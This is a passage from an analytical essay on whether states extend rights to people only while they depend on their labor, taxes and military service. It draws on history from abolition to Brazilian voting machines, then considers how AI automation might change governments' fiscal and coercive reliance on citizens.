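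Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, asks why Norway and Botswana did well while many other resource-rich economies did badly. Botswana held its first democratic elections in 1965, before its diamond mines opened. Together with Tsui's result for existing democracies, these cases suggest that it matters a great deal who controls the government when the money arrives. But early democracy does not guarantee a good outcome. Venezuela was a democracy with a large oil income for four decades after 1958, and Terry Lynn Karl argued that oil had helped keep it stable. From 1999, Hugo Chávez and then Nicolás Maduro dismantled that democracy.

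Norway is also a poor test of what happens when a state stops needing its people. Drago and Laine class Norway as a rentier state, along with Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela, but by their figures oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's state revenue, compared with 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. Taxes on the rest of the economy still pay for most of Norway's public services, and Norwegians do most of the country's work.

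Drago and Laine introduce the resource curse by comparing Norway with the Democratic Republic of Congo. They cite Congo's $24 trillion of untapped minerals, but minerals in the ground bring a government no income. Congo's state is so short of money that officials in Kananga turned to taxing ordinary households. The country also went through brutal colonial rule, a long dictatorship and two wars that drew in its neighbours. Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for their mineral wealth to explain much of the gap between them.

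Sweden is a much closer match for Norway. In 1970 both countries were democracies with high taxes and large welfare states, and they still are, although only Norway found oil.

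## Ideas, norms and imitation as causes of new rights

Between 1906 and 1919, Finland, Norway, Denmark, Iceland and Sweden all gave women the vote in national elections, although the five states needed different things from their people. Finland was a farming country under the Russian tsar, Norway had one of the world's largest merchant fleets, and Iceland had no army. But reformers in these countries read one another's arguments and met at the same congresses.

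The main alternative to the dependence thesis is that rights spread through ideas. People come to believe that a group deserves a right, movements organise to demand it, and governments copy reforms from abroad. Copying becomes easier once there is a norm, a shared expectation about how a decent government behaves. Unlike the dependence thesis, this explanation predicts that the same reform will arrive at about the same time in countries with very different armies and economies, that some groups will gain rights although no ruler needs them, and that some governments will grant rights that leave their country worse off.

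### What Britain paid to end the slave trade

Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free nearly 800,000 enslaved people in its colonies. It also spent sixty years trying to stop other countries from shipping captives across the Atlantic. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call this the most expensive moral effort by any state in modern history, and estimate what it cost in an average year between 1808 and 1867:

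| Source of loss | Share of national income |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including supplies sold to slave traders | 0.55% |
| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24% |
| Shipping of sugar | 0.23% |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slaveholders | 0.09% |
| Customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Navy, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% |

They give a total of 1.78 percent, but the items add up to 1.95. The difference equals the loss of exports to West Africa, so they may have left that out to avoid double-counting goods for slave traders. By comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23 percent of their income between 1975 and 1996 in aid that did not have to be spent on the donor's own goods. About 5,000 British people also died in the campaign, mostly of disease.

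The government's own spending on the campaign and on compensation came to only 0.14 percent. Most of the rest is business that Britain might have done if it had kept slavery, which is much harder to estimate. The true loss was smaller if the ships and money that left the sugar trade earned nearly as much elsewhere. Still, Britain clearly gave up a leading position, as its colonies' share of the world's sugar production fell from 55 percent in 1805 to 15 percent by 1850.

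According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), over 14 percent of the Royal Navy's fleet was on anti-slavery patrol at the peak, around 1850. The patrols freed some 150,000 people, but slave ships carried more than two million others to the Americas between 1811 and 1860.

### Whether slavery still made money

Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, denied that Britain had made a sacrifice by ending slavery. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) he argued that West Indian planters had exhausted their soil, owed large debts and survived only because British law kept cheaper foreign sugar out. In his account, industrialists who wanted free trade no longer needed the planters. "Overproduction in 1833 demanded emancipation," he wrote.

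Seymour Drescher attacked this account in *Econocide* (1977), whose title means the killing of a healthy trade. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, he showed that Britain's trade with the West Indies grew sharply from the early 1780s and began its long decline only well after 1807. The islands' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21 percent between 1803 and 1807. Britain had also just conquered fertile land in Guiana and Trinidad. Planters there needed new captives to expand or even maintain their workforce, because so many enslaved people died. Between 1807 and 1834 the enslaved population fell by about a quarter in the newer sugar colonies and by a tenth in Jamaica.

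Kaufmann and Pape treat Williams's theory as discredited, but Ryden's *Does Decline Make Sense?* (2001) revived part of it. Both sides had relied on London sugar prices, which included wartime shipping costs and general inflation. Ryden collected prices from local sales in Jamaica, mostly in one parish, and adjusted them for inflation. These adjusted prices fell by more than 40 percent between 1795 and 1807. Starting in 1795 exaggerates the decline, because a slave revolution in Haiti had recently cut off the largest rival supply and pushed prices up. Even so, planters could have been selling more sugar, as Drescher found, while earning less on each barrel. Ryden's later book, *West Indian slavery and British abolition, 1783-1807*, argues that the weak sugar economy after 1799 helped abolition pass.

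Petley (2012), in *Rethinking the fall of the planter class*, finds that the planters' economic crisis mainly hit older colonies such as Jamaica. Many planters in Guiana and Trinidad still had good prospects in 1833, so economic decline explains emancipation less well than it explains the 1807 vote to abolish the slave trade.

Neither Drescher's argument nor Williams's supports the dependence thesis, because in both, Britain's need for enslaved people's labor had helped to keep them enslaved. In Drescher's account, Britain freed them while their forced labor still made it money, and in Williams's, they became free because Britain needed their work less. Planters in the American South similarly stopped fighting federal welfare once machines picked their cotton.

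### Belief, votes and revolt

The core supporters of Britain's campaign against the slave trade were Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England. They believed that slavery kept Africans from salvation and that God would punish England for allowing it. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, wrote in 1774 that if the Caribbean islands needed slaves, "it were better that all those islands should remain uncultivated forever". In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade although they expected to lose exports to Africa. Petitions in 1791 and 1792 carried about 390,000 signatures, equal to almost a fifth of Britain's adult men.

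Most petitioners could not vote, but their petitions put the slave trade on Parliament's agenda. The House of Commons voted in 1792 to end the trade, but the House of Lords delayed the matter, and the French Revolution then made conservatives afraid of any reform. Kaufmann and Pape think the campaign succeeded because of party politics. In 1807 conservatives could please the public by ending the slave trade, and doing so threatened their power much less than electoral reform did. After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 percent of voters and could insist on emancipation.

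Enslaved people also made slavery harder to maintain. Tens of thousands of them rebelled in Jamaica at the end of 1831, and British ministers had reason to expect more revolts. Moral belief best explains why so many British people demanded abolition, but the timing of abolition also depended on votes and the fear of more revolts.

Other governments had reasons beyond Britain's example for ending their slave trades. In 1792 Denmark decided to end its slave trade, partly because its ministers expected Britain and France to do the same and then put pressure on smaller countries. Brazil, the largest remaining market, acted against the trade in 1850, after British warships had entered its ports. *Myths and Lessons of Liberal Intervention* argues that accounts of this episode exaggerate the navy's role and neglect Brazil's own decisions.

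### Women's suffrage from New Zealand to Switzerland

Every state has always needed women's work, and armies need the sons women raise. Because this need hardly changes, it can't explain why women gained the vote when they did. A defender of the dependence thesis has to point to something new, such as women's work in munitions factories during the First World War.

New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, in peacetime and without a mass army. An American temperance campaigner had toured the colony in 1885 and inspired a national women's organisation, which then campaigned for suffrage. Nearly 32,000 women, almost a quarter of the adult European women in the colony, signed petitions in 1893. The bill passed the upper house by 20 votes to 18. Two opponents of women's suffrage voted for it to embarrass the prime minister.

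Like Britain, France relied on women in its munitions factories. Its lower house voted for women's suffrage in 1919 by 329 to 95, but the Senate blocked it until the Second World War. Many senators belonged to an anticlerical party and feared that women would vote as their priests advised.

Swiss men rejected votes for women by two to one in a referendum in 1959, and accepted them by about the same margin in 1971. The Swiss economy and army's need for women did not grow enough in those twelve years to explain the change. International opinion probably had more influence. In 1968 the government proposed to sign the European Convention on Human Rights with an exception that would let it keep denying women the vote, which set off large protests. Switzerland was also unusual in requiring a majority of male voters to agree, which helps explain why the change took so long.

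In *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship* (1997), Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan studied when 133 countries adopted women's suffrage between 1890 and 1990. As the century went on, domestic conditions, including politics and organisations, mattered less, while international links and influences mattered more. They conclude that the vote had become a standard part of being a nation-state. By then a new state could put women's suffrage in its constitution without a strong domestic movement for it.

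However, countries can adopt the same law for different reasons. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, sorts them into four groups:

| How women gained the vote | Share of countries |
|---|---|
| After some men already had it | 44% |
| A conqueror or colonial power imposed it | 28% |
| In one reform for all citizens | 15% |
| Mixed cases, often when democracy returned | 14% |

Teele argues that in the largest group, politicians weighed how women would vote. In *Forging the Franchise* (2018), which covers Britain, France and the United States, she finds that politicians supported suffrage when they needed new voters and thought they could win women's votes. Women's movements could influence that decision by showing that they could organise voters. This is a kind of need, but it exists only where politicians already compete in elections, and it is for women's votes rather than their work.

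In the United States, suffragists won significant voting rights in 29 states before the national amendment of 1920. McCammon, Campbell and colleagues (2001) found in *How Movements Win* that changes in gender relations helped these movements succeed, as did their own organisation and political openings. Women's growing work outside the home may therefore have mattered because it changed what people thought women could do. Similarly, in the British debate over soldiers in 1917, military service made the old voting rules look unfair.

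Wars could also bring reform without making women more useful to the state. *War, revolution, and the expansion of women's political representation* argues that conflicts often replaced the ruling elite and forced countries to rewrite their constitutions, which gave women's organisations a chance to press for reform. In Latin America, most countries gave women the vote after the Second World War, although the region had done little of the fighting. *Motivation Alignment, Historical Cleavages, and Women's Suffrage in Latin America* links the timing to postwar political realignments and to democratic norms abroad.

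### How democracy spreads between neighbours

In *Diffusion and the International Context of Democratization* (2006), Gleditsch and Ward found that since 1815 a country with mostly democratic neighbours has had about a 75 percent chance of being a democracy, compared with 14 percent for a country with mostly undemocratic ones. Because this difference could simply reflect neighbours' similar incomes and histories, they estimated each country's yearly chance of changing regime between 1951 and 1998, allowing for income, economic growth and civil war. They counted countries within 500 kilometres as neighbours.

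Autocracies were less likely to last if more of their neighbours were democracies, and less likely still if a neighbour had just become one. For an autocracy with no democratic neighbours and a 1 percent chance of becoming democratic in a given year, being surrounded by democracies would raise that chance to about 5 percent, and a recent transition next door would raise it to about 7 percent. These figures are based on the study's coefficients and assume the version of its model that best matches the overall rate. Higher income made no significant difference to whether an autocracy became democratic.

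The paper also states that democratic neighbours make existing democracies more likely to break down. This must be a slip, because the coefficient shows the opposite.

One study found that autocracies were more likely to become democratic after a long peace on their own territory, when they presumably needed soldiers less. This fits poorly with the idea that rulers trade votes for military service. Ingesson and colleagues, however, found that countries extended the vote to poorer men more often when they fought wars with conscripts. The two studies cover different periods and reforms, so both may be right.

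Gleditsch and Ward had no measure of conscription or of how much a government relied on taxes. If neighbouring governments' needs for conscripts and taxes rose and fell together, what looks like imitation in their results could be a shared need. Brinks and Coppedge (2006), in *Diffusion is No Illusion*, still found effects from abroad after correcting for many statistical problems that could make independent changes look like diffusion. But some of these effects came from power rather than persuasion, since countries in the American sphere of influence became more democratic relative to others.

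Imitation explains when people demanded rights much better than whether they got them. A revolution in Paris brought down the French king on 24 February 1848, and by 18 March there had been uprisings in Vienna and Berlin. No state's need for its people changed that fast. The political scientist Kurt Weyland argues in *Making Waves* (2014) that people elsewhere jumped to conclusions from the success in Paris and underestimated how strong their own rulers were. Most of the uprisings failed. Later waves, such as the one in Latin America in the 1970s and 1980s, spread more slowly but succeeded more often. Weyland thinks this was because party and union leaders, who had better information, decided when to act.

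Seva Gunitsky's *Aftershocks* (2017) attributes waves of regime change to sudden shifts in the balance between great powers. A rising power can impose its institutions, reward countries that adopt them or attract imitators. Many countries became democracies after the First World War and again after the Soviet collapse. In the 1930s, when democracies were in a slump and Germany was recovering, many governments borrowed from fascism. After 1945 the Soviet Union imposed communism on much of Eastern Europe. If rights spread mainly because people recognised their moral value, their spread would probably not follow the fortunes of great powers so closely.

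### Whether competition favors states that include people

A defender of the dependence thesis can use Gunitsky's account to argue that democracies may have become powerful because free and educated citizens fought and worked better, leading other countries to copy them. Reforms would then spread through ideas, but which ideas survived would depend on what states needed. The summary of Duvenaud's interview presents this version of the thesis.

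Competition that works only by destroying weaker states is slow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fifth of all states include most of their people. In each decade 98 percent of these survive, compared with 90 percent of the others, and new states resemble the survivors. The ratio of inclusive states to others then grows by about 9 percent a decade, so inclusive states would take around 325 years to go from a fifth of all states to four fifths. But women's suffrage spread from one country in 1893 to most of the world by 1960, and conquest has destroyed few states since 1945. Competition must therefore have worked mostly by leading governments to copy successful rivals.

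It is also uncertain whether inclusive states had the advantage in war that this requires. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam reported in *Democracies at War* (2002) that democracies had won 93 percent of the wars they started, compared with 60 percent for dictatorships, partly because democracies choose easier wars. In 2009 Alexander Downes found that the advantage was no longer significant once he counted draws and reclassified countries that joined wars late. Onorato and colleagues found that democracies mobilised a slightly larger share of their people, but this doesn't show that they fought better.

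The economic evidence is stronger. Acemoglu and three co-authors estimated in 2019 that becoming a democracy raised a country's income per person by about 20 percent over 25 years. That gain is worth having, but it is hard for other governments to notice because it takes a generation to appear.

Competition has often rewarded coercion too. *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution* (Heblich, Redding and Voth, 2022) estimates that wealth from slavery raised Britain's income by the equivalent of about a decade of economic growth. Poland's nobles had a powerful assembly, and their more autocratic neighbours took the whole country. After Prussia defeated France in 1871, Japan replaced its French military advisers with Germans. Japan's 1889 constitution drew on Prussia's and left the emperor in control of ministers and the army. By copying the victor, Japan learned how to conscript and educate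 people without letting them control the government.

### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

If competition drives the spread of rights, states that adopt a right should do better in war or production before others copy them, and the others should copy only the reforms that brought the advantage. If beliefs and norms drive it, reforms should also spread when they bring no such advantage, and whether a state copies a reform should depend more on its ties of language, religion or alliance to earlier adopters than on how successful those adopters were.

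British abolition is the best example of belief leading to new rights, because Britain accepted losses that its rivals could see. Belief also explains women's suffrage better than competition between states does, since giving women the vote did not make New Zealand a military or industrial power that others had to match. However, a defender of the competition explanation could reply that governments copied the whole set of institutions they saw in rich countries, including parts that had not made those countries rich.

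A statistical test would follow the same countries over time and measure how much they relied on soldiers, workers and taxes, and which reforms their neighbours had recently made. If neighbours' reforms still made a country's own reforms more likely among countries with similar needs, that would support imitation. Nobody seems to have carried out this test for all three kinds of dependence. Aidt and Jensen's study of revolutions abroad comes close to doing part of it, because it allowed for industrialisation, but they interpret the result as evidence that rulers feared revolution.

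Reforms in states that need little from their citizens can help test whether new rights depend on that need. Saudi Arabia, which gets most of its revenue from oil, let women vote for the first time in 2015. The government had no new need for women's taxes or military service, so it more likely wanted to look modern. But the election was for municipal councils with few powers, and the king still appointed his ministers.

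## Whether rights outlast the need that produced them

States may have granted rights because they needed people and then kept those rights for other reasons. Once a group can vote, politicians need its support to win office, even if the army and the treasury no longer need its members. Removing a right is also harder than withholding it, because the people who would lose it can vote against the change, sue or protest.

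Under the earlier decision rule, a concession is as easy to withdraw as to grant. Suppose instead that the ruler suffers a large one-time loss by withdrawing one. When a population's contribution has fallen to 10, conceding leaves the ruler 16 a year worse off than neglect. A ruler who expects ten more years in power would gain 160 by withdrawing the concession, so it survives if the one-time loss is greater than that. It becomes less secure if the ruler gains control of the courts and police, because the loss from withdrawing it is then smaller.

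### Voting machines in Brazil

The best evidence on what the vote does by itself comes from Brazil, where a change in voting equipment let more poor people cast valid ballots. Until the mid-1990s, Brazilians voted for state legislators by writing a candidate's name or five-digit number on a paper ballot. About 23 percent of adults could not read or write a simple note, and officials discarded many ballots as blank or faulty. The government then introduced a voting machine to count votes faster. It had a telephone-style keypad, showed the candidate's photograph and warned voters who typed a wrong number. Its chief designer called the fall in wasted votes "a surprise".

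*Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (Fujiwara 2015) compares Brazilian municipalities just above and just below a size cutoff for electronic voting. Because voting machines were scarce in 1998, most states used them only in municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters. Municipalities near the cutoff were otherwise similar, but the machines raised the share of valid votes by more than 10 percentage points, and by 15 to 18 points where illiteracy was above the median. Turnout did not change, so the machines in effect gave the vote to about a tenth of the electorate, most of them people with little education.

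State governments fund part of Brazil's public health system, which poorer people rely on most, so Fujiwara compared states. A state with 80 percent of its voters in large municipalities switched to the machines mostly in 1998, while a state with 30 percent switched mostly in 2002, when everyone used them. Fujiwara found that health spending grew faster in states like the first after 1998 and in states like the second after 2002, as expected if the newly counted votes affected policy. A complete switch to machines raised health care's share of a state's budget by 3.4 percentage points over eight years, compared with an average share of 9.9 percent.

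Among mothers who had not finished primary school, the share of babies born underweight fell by about half a percentage point, from an average of 7.7 percent. These mothers also seemed to have more prenatal visits, though that estimate is less precise. There were no such changes among more educated mothers. The comparison covers only Brazil's 27 states, but any other cause of these changes would have had to favor one group of states after the first election and the other group after the second.

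The machines did not make poor Brazilians more useful as workers, soldiers or taxpayers, yet their states served them better. Total state spending did not detectably change, so the votes shifted money to health care from other uses, mainly administration.

### Votes for American women and Black southerners

American states gave women the vote at different times, so the economist Grant Miller could look for changes that followed each state's law. In *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008), he found that child mortality fell by 8 to 15 percent, or about 20,000 deaths a year nationwide. Fujiwara reports that public health spending rose by 36 percent within a year of suffrage and by 81 percent after five years. Much of the money paid for door-to-door hygiene campaigns. Deaths fell only from infectious diseases that better hygiene can prevent,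 so a general rise in living standards is an unlikely explanation.

School spending per pupil in the South also rose by 29 percent, according to research that Kose, Kuka and Shenhav (2018) summarise. Studies of Europe usually find that extending the vote had much smaller effects on spending, if any.

The effect of women's votes depended on how politicians expected women to vote. In 1921, a year after women won the vote nationally, Congress funded clinics and nurses for mothers and infants. By 1929 politicians had learned that women did not vote as a bloc, and Congress let the programme lapse.

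The Voting Rights Act of 1965 provides a similar test. It removed literacy tests in seven of the eleven southern states. Just before the Act, fewer than 8 percent of Black adults in Mississippi were registered to vote, but by 1967 more than half of Black adults were registered in every southern state, according to a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research (2012).

In *Valuing the Vote*, Cascio and Washington (2012) studied how this affected the money states gave to counties. They compared counties with larger and smaller Black populations over 20 years, before and after the Act, and checked whether the funding gap changed more in states that had used literacy tests than in southern states that had not. This removes the influence of anything that affected heavily Black counties throughout the South, such as new federal programmes.

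Salon's *How the prison industrial complex is corrupting American elections* (2015) reports that state funds per person rose by an extra 0.57 percent for each percentage point of Black population, or about 16 percent in a county that was 29 percent Black. A 10 percent rise in turnout brought roughly 10 percent more state money. The study tracks money only to the county level, so it can't show how much of it local officials spent on Black residents.

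Machines were taking over the cotton harvest in these years, so planters needed fewer Black farm workers just as their counties began to receive more money. The dependence thesis predicts the opposite for those workers, but southern factories and cities still needed Black labor.

### Why states pay pensioners

Retired people are the largest group that rich states serve generously but need little from. They no longer fight and mostly don't work. They do pay some taxes and look after grandchildren, but on balance they cost the treasury money. Yet public pensions cost about 8 percent of GDP on average across the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and about 16 percent in Italy. The OECD's figures also show that people over 65 have almost nine-tenths of the population's average income.

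Votes partly explain why states keep supporting pensioners. In the 2020 American election, about three-quarters of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with about half of those aged 18 to 24. In 2024 Britain's new Labour government took a winter heating payment away from about 10 million pensioners. Labour did badly in local elections the following May, and in June the government restored the payment to most of them.

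South Korea shows that votes alone do not protect older people from poverty. Older Koreans vote at high rates, but almost 40 percent of people over 65 are poor by the OECD's measure, the highest rate in the organisation. The national pension began only in 1988, and many of them therefore paid in for just a few years or not at all. Politicians did respond to older voters. The government introduced a basic pension in 2014, following a promise in the previous presidential campaign, but it was small.

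Past contributions matter a great deal, partly because people regard a pension they have paid for as their own. President Franklin Roosevelt said he had funded American pensions from workers' contributions so that "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program". The Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that workers have no property right to these benefits, but politicians have still been reluctant to cut them for people already retired.

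Younger voters have their own reasons to support pensions. Many would otherwise have to support their parents, and most expect to grow old themselves. Unemployment benefits get less of this support, because most workers don't expect to be out of work for long.

Comparisons with autocracies suggest that older people's votes are not the main reason pensions exist. *Social Security and Democracy* (Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin, 2001) reports that democracies spend no more on pensions than autocracies with similar incomes and populations, and perhaps slightly less. It also reports that very different political histories could lead to the same pension policy in South American and southern European countries.

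In *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?* (2004), the same economists compared 142 countries from 1960 to 1990. They found no difference in redistribution, though they had expected democracies to redistribute more. Democracies differed mainly in placing fewer limits on competition for public office. Other studies, some of which Fujiwara cites, do find that countries spend more after they become democratic.

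These results can fit the evidence from Brazil and the American South, where votes changed who received public money. A national total can hide large differences in who receives it. China, for example, pays most elderly villagers roughly 200 yuan a month, while retired urban employees receive more than 3,000 on average. Urban employees paid in far more, but villagers also cannot vote for a government that would narrow the gap.

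### After conscription ended

The end of conscription removed one of the needs that may have helped poorer men win the vote. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960, and the United States ended its draft in 1973. Most of continental Europe followed after the Cold War.

None of these countries took the vote away from the men it had stopped drafting. Britain lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1969, nine years after the last call-up. The United States did the same in 1971, when campaigners could still argue that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote, and it kept the lower age after the draft ended. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) finds that the American score for suffrage has not changed in more than 50 years. That score measures who has a legal right to vote, so it does not capture practical obstacles such as long queues.

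Social spending did not fall either. By OECD figures, it rose in France from roughly 28 percent of GDP when conscription ended in 2001 to just over 30 percent in recent years, and in Germany from about 25 percent in 2011 to about 28 percent. Much of this increase reflects ageing populations, so it doesn't show that these governments became more generous.

The treatment of young people is a better test, since young men had been the conscripts. In 1962, two years after its last call-up, Britain made local authorities pay university students' fees and, depending on their parents' income, their living costs. It did not introduce tuition fees until 1998. Other well-known cuts also did not closely follow the end of the draft. Germany reduced benefits for the long-term unemployed in 2005, six years before it suspended conscription, and the United States tightened welfare for poor families 23 years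 after ending its draft.

This evidence suggests that rights can outlast the need for soldiers. We can infer much less from it about what would happen if the need for workers and taxes faded too, because former conscripts still worked and paid taxes.

### Black southerners lose the vote

In the American South, Black men lost the vote while planters still badly needed their labor and used the law to keep them working. The Fifteenth Amendment remained in the Constitution throughout. In 1890 the House of Representatives passed a bill for federal supervision of elections, but the Senate dropped it the next year. In 1898 the Supreme Court upheld Mississippi's literacy test and poll tax. By then the Republicans, who had depended on Black voters in the South, could win national elections without them.

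Suresh Naidu estimated the effects of these voting restrictions in a 2012 study by comparing neighbouring counties on either side of state borders. Poll taxes and literacy tests each reduced turnout by 8 to 22 percent. The number of teachers per child fell by 10 to 23 percent in black schools but did not change significantly in white schools. Farmland became about 7 percent more valuable, which suggests that landowners gained from the restrictions.

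Together with Cascio and Washington's results, this is strong evidence that the vote itself affects public services, which worsened when Black southerners lost it and improved when they regained it. But they lost it even though they were needed as workers, which shows that a right can disappear when its holders are a minority, local rulers want it gone and allies elsewhere stop defending it.

### Recent losses of political freedom

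Political freedom has also declined recently in countries that still depend on their people. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025, up from 12 in 2005. They estimate that 74 percent of the world's people live in autocracies. The United States fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025 on their liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1. It fell mainly because Congress and the courts restrained the president less and the government put more pressure on the media.

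Four of the five researchers who lead the underlying data project think the report overstates the global decline. In a commentary printed with it, they point out that the average country's score fell only from 0.374 to 0.372 in 2025, and that 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change. In the recent decline, governments have more often censored the media or harassed civic groups, and in several countries soldiers have seized power. The researchers note that the decline does not come from restrictions on who can vote.

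The vote has therefore lasted longer than the freedoms that make it useful. A government that controls the news can let everyone vote and still make itself hard to remove. Even so, elections sometimes reverse the damage, as in Poland in 2023 and Botswana in 2024. Nord and colleagues report that about 70 percent of recent episodes of growing autocracy have turned around, but their definition of a turnaround is generous enough to include Thailand, which remained an autocracy throughout.

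These losses are hard to explain by a fall in need. The American and Indian governments still depended on workers and taxpayers when their countries' scores fell. A defender of the thesis could say that need is only one influence among several, but then being needed protects citizens less than Duvenaud's remark implies.

### Electorates that still work

Defenders have a better reply to the evidence that rights last, which is that none of these electorates had lost its economic importance as a whole. Most voters work, and they fund pensions in the hope of receiving the same treatment later. Brazil's poorest voters had jobs and paid taxes on what they bought. The men whom European armies stopped drafting went to work instead. A politician who took the vote away from pensioners or any of these other groups would have alarmed relatives, employers and other voters whom the state needed.

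This reply is reasonable, but it changes the thesis from a claim that states serve the people they need to a claim that they also serve people they don't need, as long as those people belong to an electorate that is useful overall. The change also makes the thesis much harder to test, because the electorate in almost every democracy, including oil-rich Norway, has mostly worked and paid taxes.

Kuwait comes closer to an exception, because the state could largely do without its voters' money and labor. Its elected parliament still lasted six decades, with two long suspensions. But the emir could close it whenever he chose, and the voters could not remove him.

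## What carries over when AI replaces human contributions

Several writers on AI expect most governments to end up roughly where Kuwait's was, able to do without their citizens' money and labor. Kulveit and colleagues think governments will take more of their revenue from AI profits, use automated police and soldiers, and let AI systems draft, interpret and apply much of the law. They expect rivalry between states, the lower cost of AI officials and the promise of tighter control to speed this up. In their milder scenario, services improve and elections continue, but politicians rely so heavily on AI that votes change little. In their worse scenario, the state treats people as a threat or a nuisance.

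Drago and Laine expect governments to stop funding schools and benefits once educated, healthy citizens no longer bring in revenue. Von Knebel asks which causes of democracy would survive automation. He expects rulers to need fewer soldiers and skilled workers, and to find repression easier. He also thinks AI could help autocrats process the kind of information that overwhelmed Soviet planners. Autocrats might still provide basic services, as the Gulf monarchies do, and he suspects that such regimes would be especially stable.

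### How much tax comes from wages

According to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025), its members on average drew 23.7 percent of their tax revenue from personal income tax in 2023, 25.5 percent from social security contributions and 11.9 percent from taxes on company profits. People also pay income tax on pensions, investments and self-employment, but in a separate chapter the OECD (2025) estimates that wages supplied between 60 and 80 percent of personal income tax in 15 of 29 countries. If 70 percent is typical, income tax on wages and social security contributions together bring in a little over 40 percent of all revenue, about three and a half times as much as taxes on company profits.

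Suppose the labor share in an average OECD country halves from 60 to 30 percent, and the lost wages become income for the owners of capital. If tax rates stay the same, and taxes on company profits grow in line with all capital income, revenue changes as follows:

| Source of tax | Now (% of GDP) | After the labor share halves |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 15.0 | 7.5 |
| Company profits | 3.8 | 6.7 |
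| Everything else, mainly consumption | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Total | 33.7 | 29.1 |

To recover the missing 4.6 points from companies, the government would have to raise its tax rate on profits by about 70 percent. Companies would then supply about a third of its revenue, close to the share Norway gets from oil. Drago and Laine write that the curse will be taking hold when other states' revenue looks like that of Norway, Saudi Arabia or Congo. But Norway is also their main example of a country that escaped the curse, so having revenue like that would be weak evidence of how a government will treat its people.

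The example also assumes that the economy stays the same size. If AI doubled output while the labor share halved, workers would earn as much as before and pay as much tax. If they stopped paying, the government would lose the same amount as before but could afford the loss more easily.

People without wages would still pay consumption taxes, which now supply about 31 percent of revenue. But if they live on state benefits, the government is only getting back part of what it paid them, so it would lose nothing overall by cutting the benefits and giving up the tax on them.

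*Position* proposes a token tax, a charge on the use of AI models that the customer's country collects at the point of sale. Such a tax could replace lost revenue, but it would not make the government need its citizens again. *Position* urges governments to introduce the tax before they lose the incentive to do so. This helps citizens only if governments keep spending the money on them after that incentive has gone, and under the strict dependence thesis, they would not. *Position* also wrongly claims that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

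### The falling labor share

Workers in American nonfarm businesses received 52.8 percent of the sector's income in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share recorded up to then, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The labor share index in the Bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) fell another 0.7 percent in the third quarter, which implies a share of about 52.4 percent. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) gives a figure of 66.2 percent for late 1960.

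On a broader measure, pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), this could be the only year since 1929 when workers received less than half.

Modern AI can't explain most of the decline in labor's share of US national income. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports a speech by Barr, a Federal Reserve official, who said the decline began in 2001. By Haver Analytics' measure, which excludes taxes on production and imports, labor's share fell from 69 percent in 2000 to 61 percent in 2022. The further drop that many people expect from AI had not happened through early 2026. The two quarterly falls since then could be the start of that drop or an ordinary fluctuation.

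Studies of particular places and jobs give more direct evidence. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in 2025 that employment of young workers in the American occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to other jobs, while experienced workers were unaffected. (*Position* misreports this as a rise in unemployment.) *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites research that found AI development lowered the labor share across European regions.

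Whether the labor share keeps falling depends on how easily AI can replace people. Growiec and colleagues model an economy that needs both machines and thinking, and in which people or AI can do the thinking. It follows from their equations that the ratio of what people earn for this work to what the owners of AI earn is

β / (1 − β) × (H / AI)^ω,

where H is the amount of human work, AI is the amount of AI work and β is the weight of human work. The exponent ω is negative if people need AI as a tool and AI needs people, and positive if AI can do every essential task alone. Let β be one-half, and suppose AI work grows from the same amount as human work to 16 times as much. If ω is −0.5, people's share of the earnings rises from 50 to 80 percent. If ω is 0.5, it falls to 20 percent. The same growth in AI could therefore make workers more valuable or much less so.

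People might also keep their jobs but lose the power to strike. The essay *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* supposes that AI runs the factories and trucks while people work as therapists, personal chefs and fitness instructors. Nothing vital would stop if they all walked out. Rich countries have already moved most of their workers into services without becoming less democratic. The essay acknowledges this objection but argues that the remaining truck drivers and dockers can still paralyse a country on everyone else's behalf, a claim it admits is hard to test. It also overlooks that a government funded partly by chefs' and therapists' income tax still needs them to work. And strikes in vital industries have won higher wages more often than they have won the vote, so losing this power might hurt pay more than political rights.

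### Soldiers, police and officials who can't refuse

Kulveit and colleagues argue that human security forces restrain a government in two ways. The government can't badly mistreat the part of the population it recruits them from, and any of them may refuse an order.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an order to fire on a crowd goes through ten commanders, each with a 90 percent chance of obeying regardless of what the others do. The chance that all ten obey is 35 percent. If a single operator, as likely to obey as each commander, controls the same force through AI, the chance is 90 percent. Real soldiers watch one another, so they are more likely to obey or refuse together, but a ruler who relies on fewer people still has fewer who might refuse.

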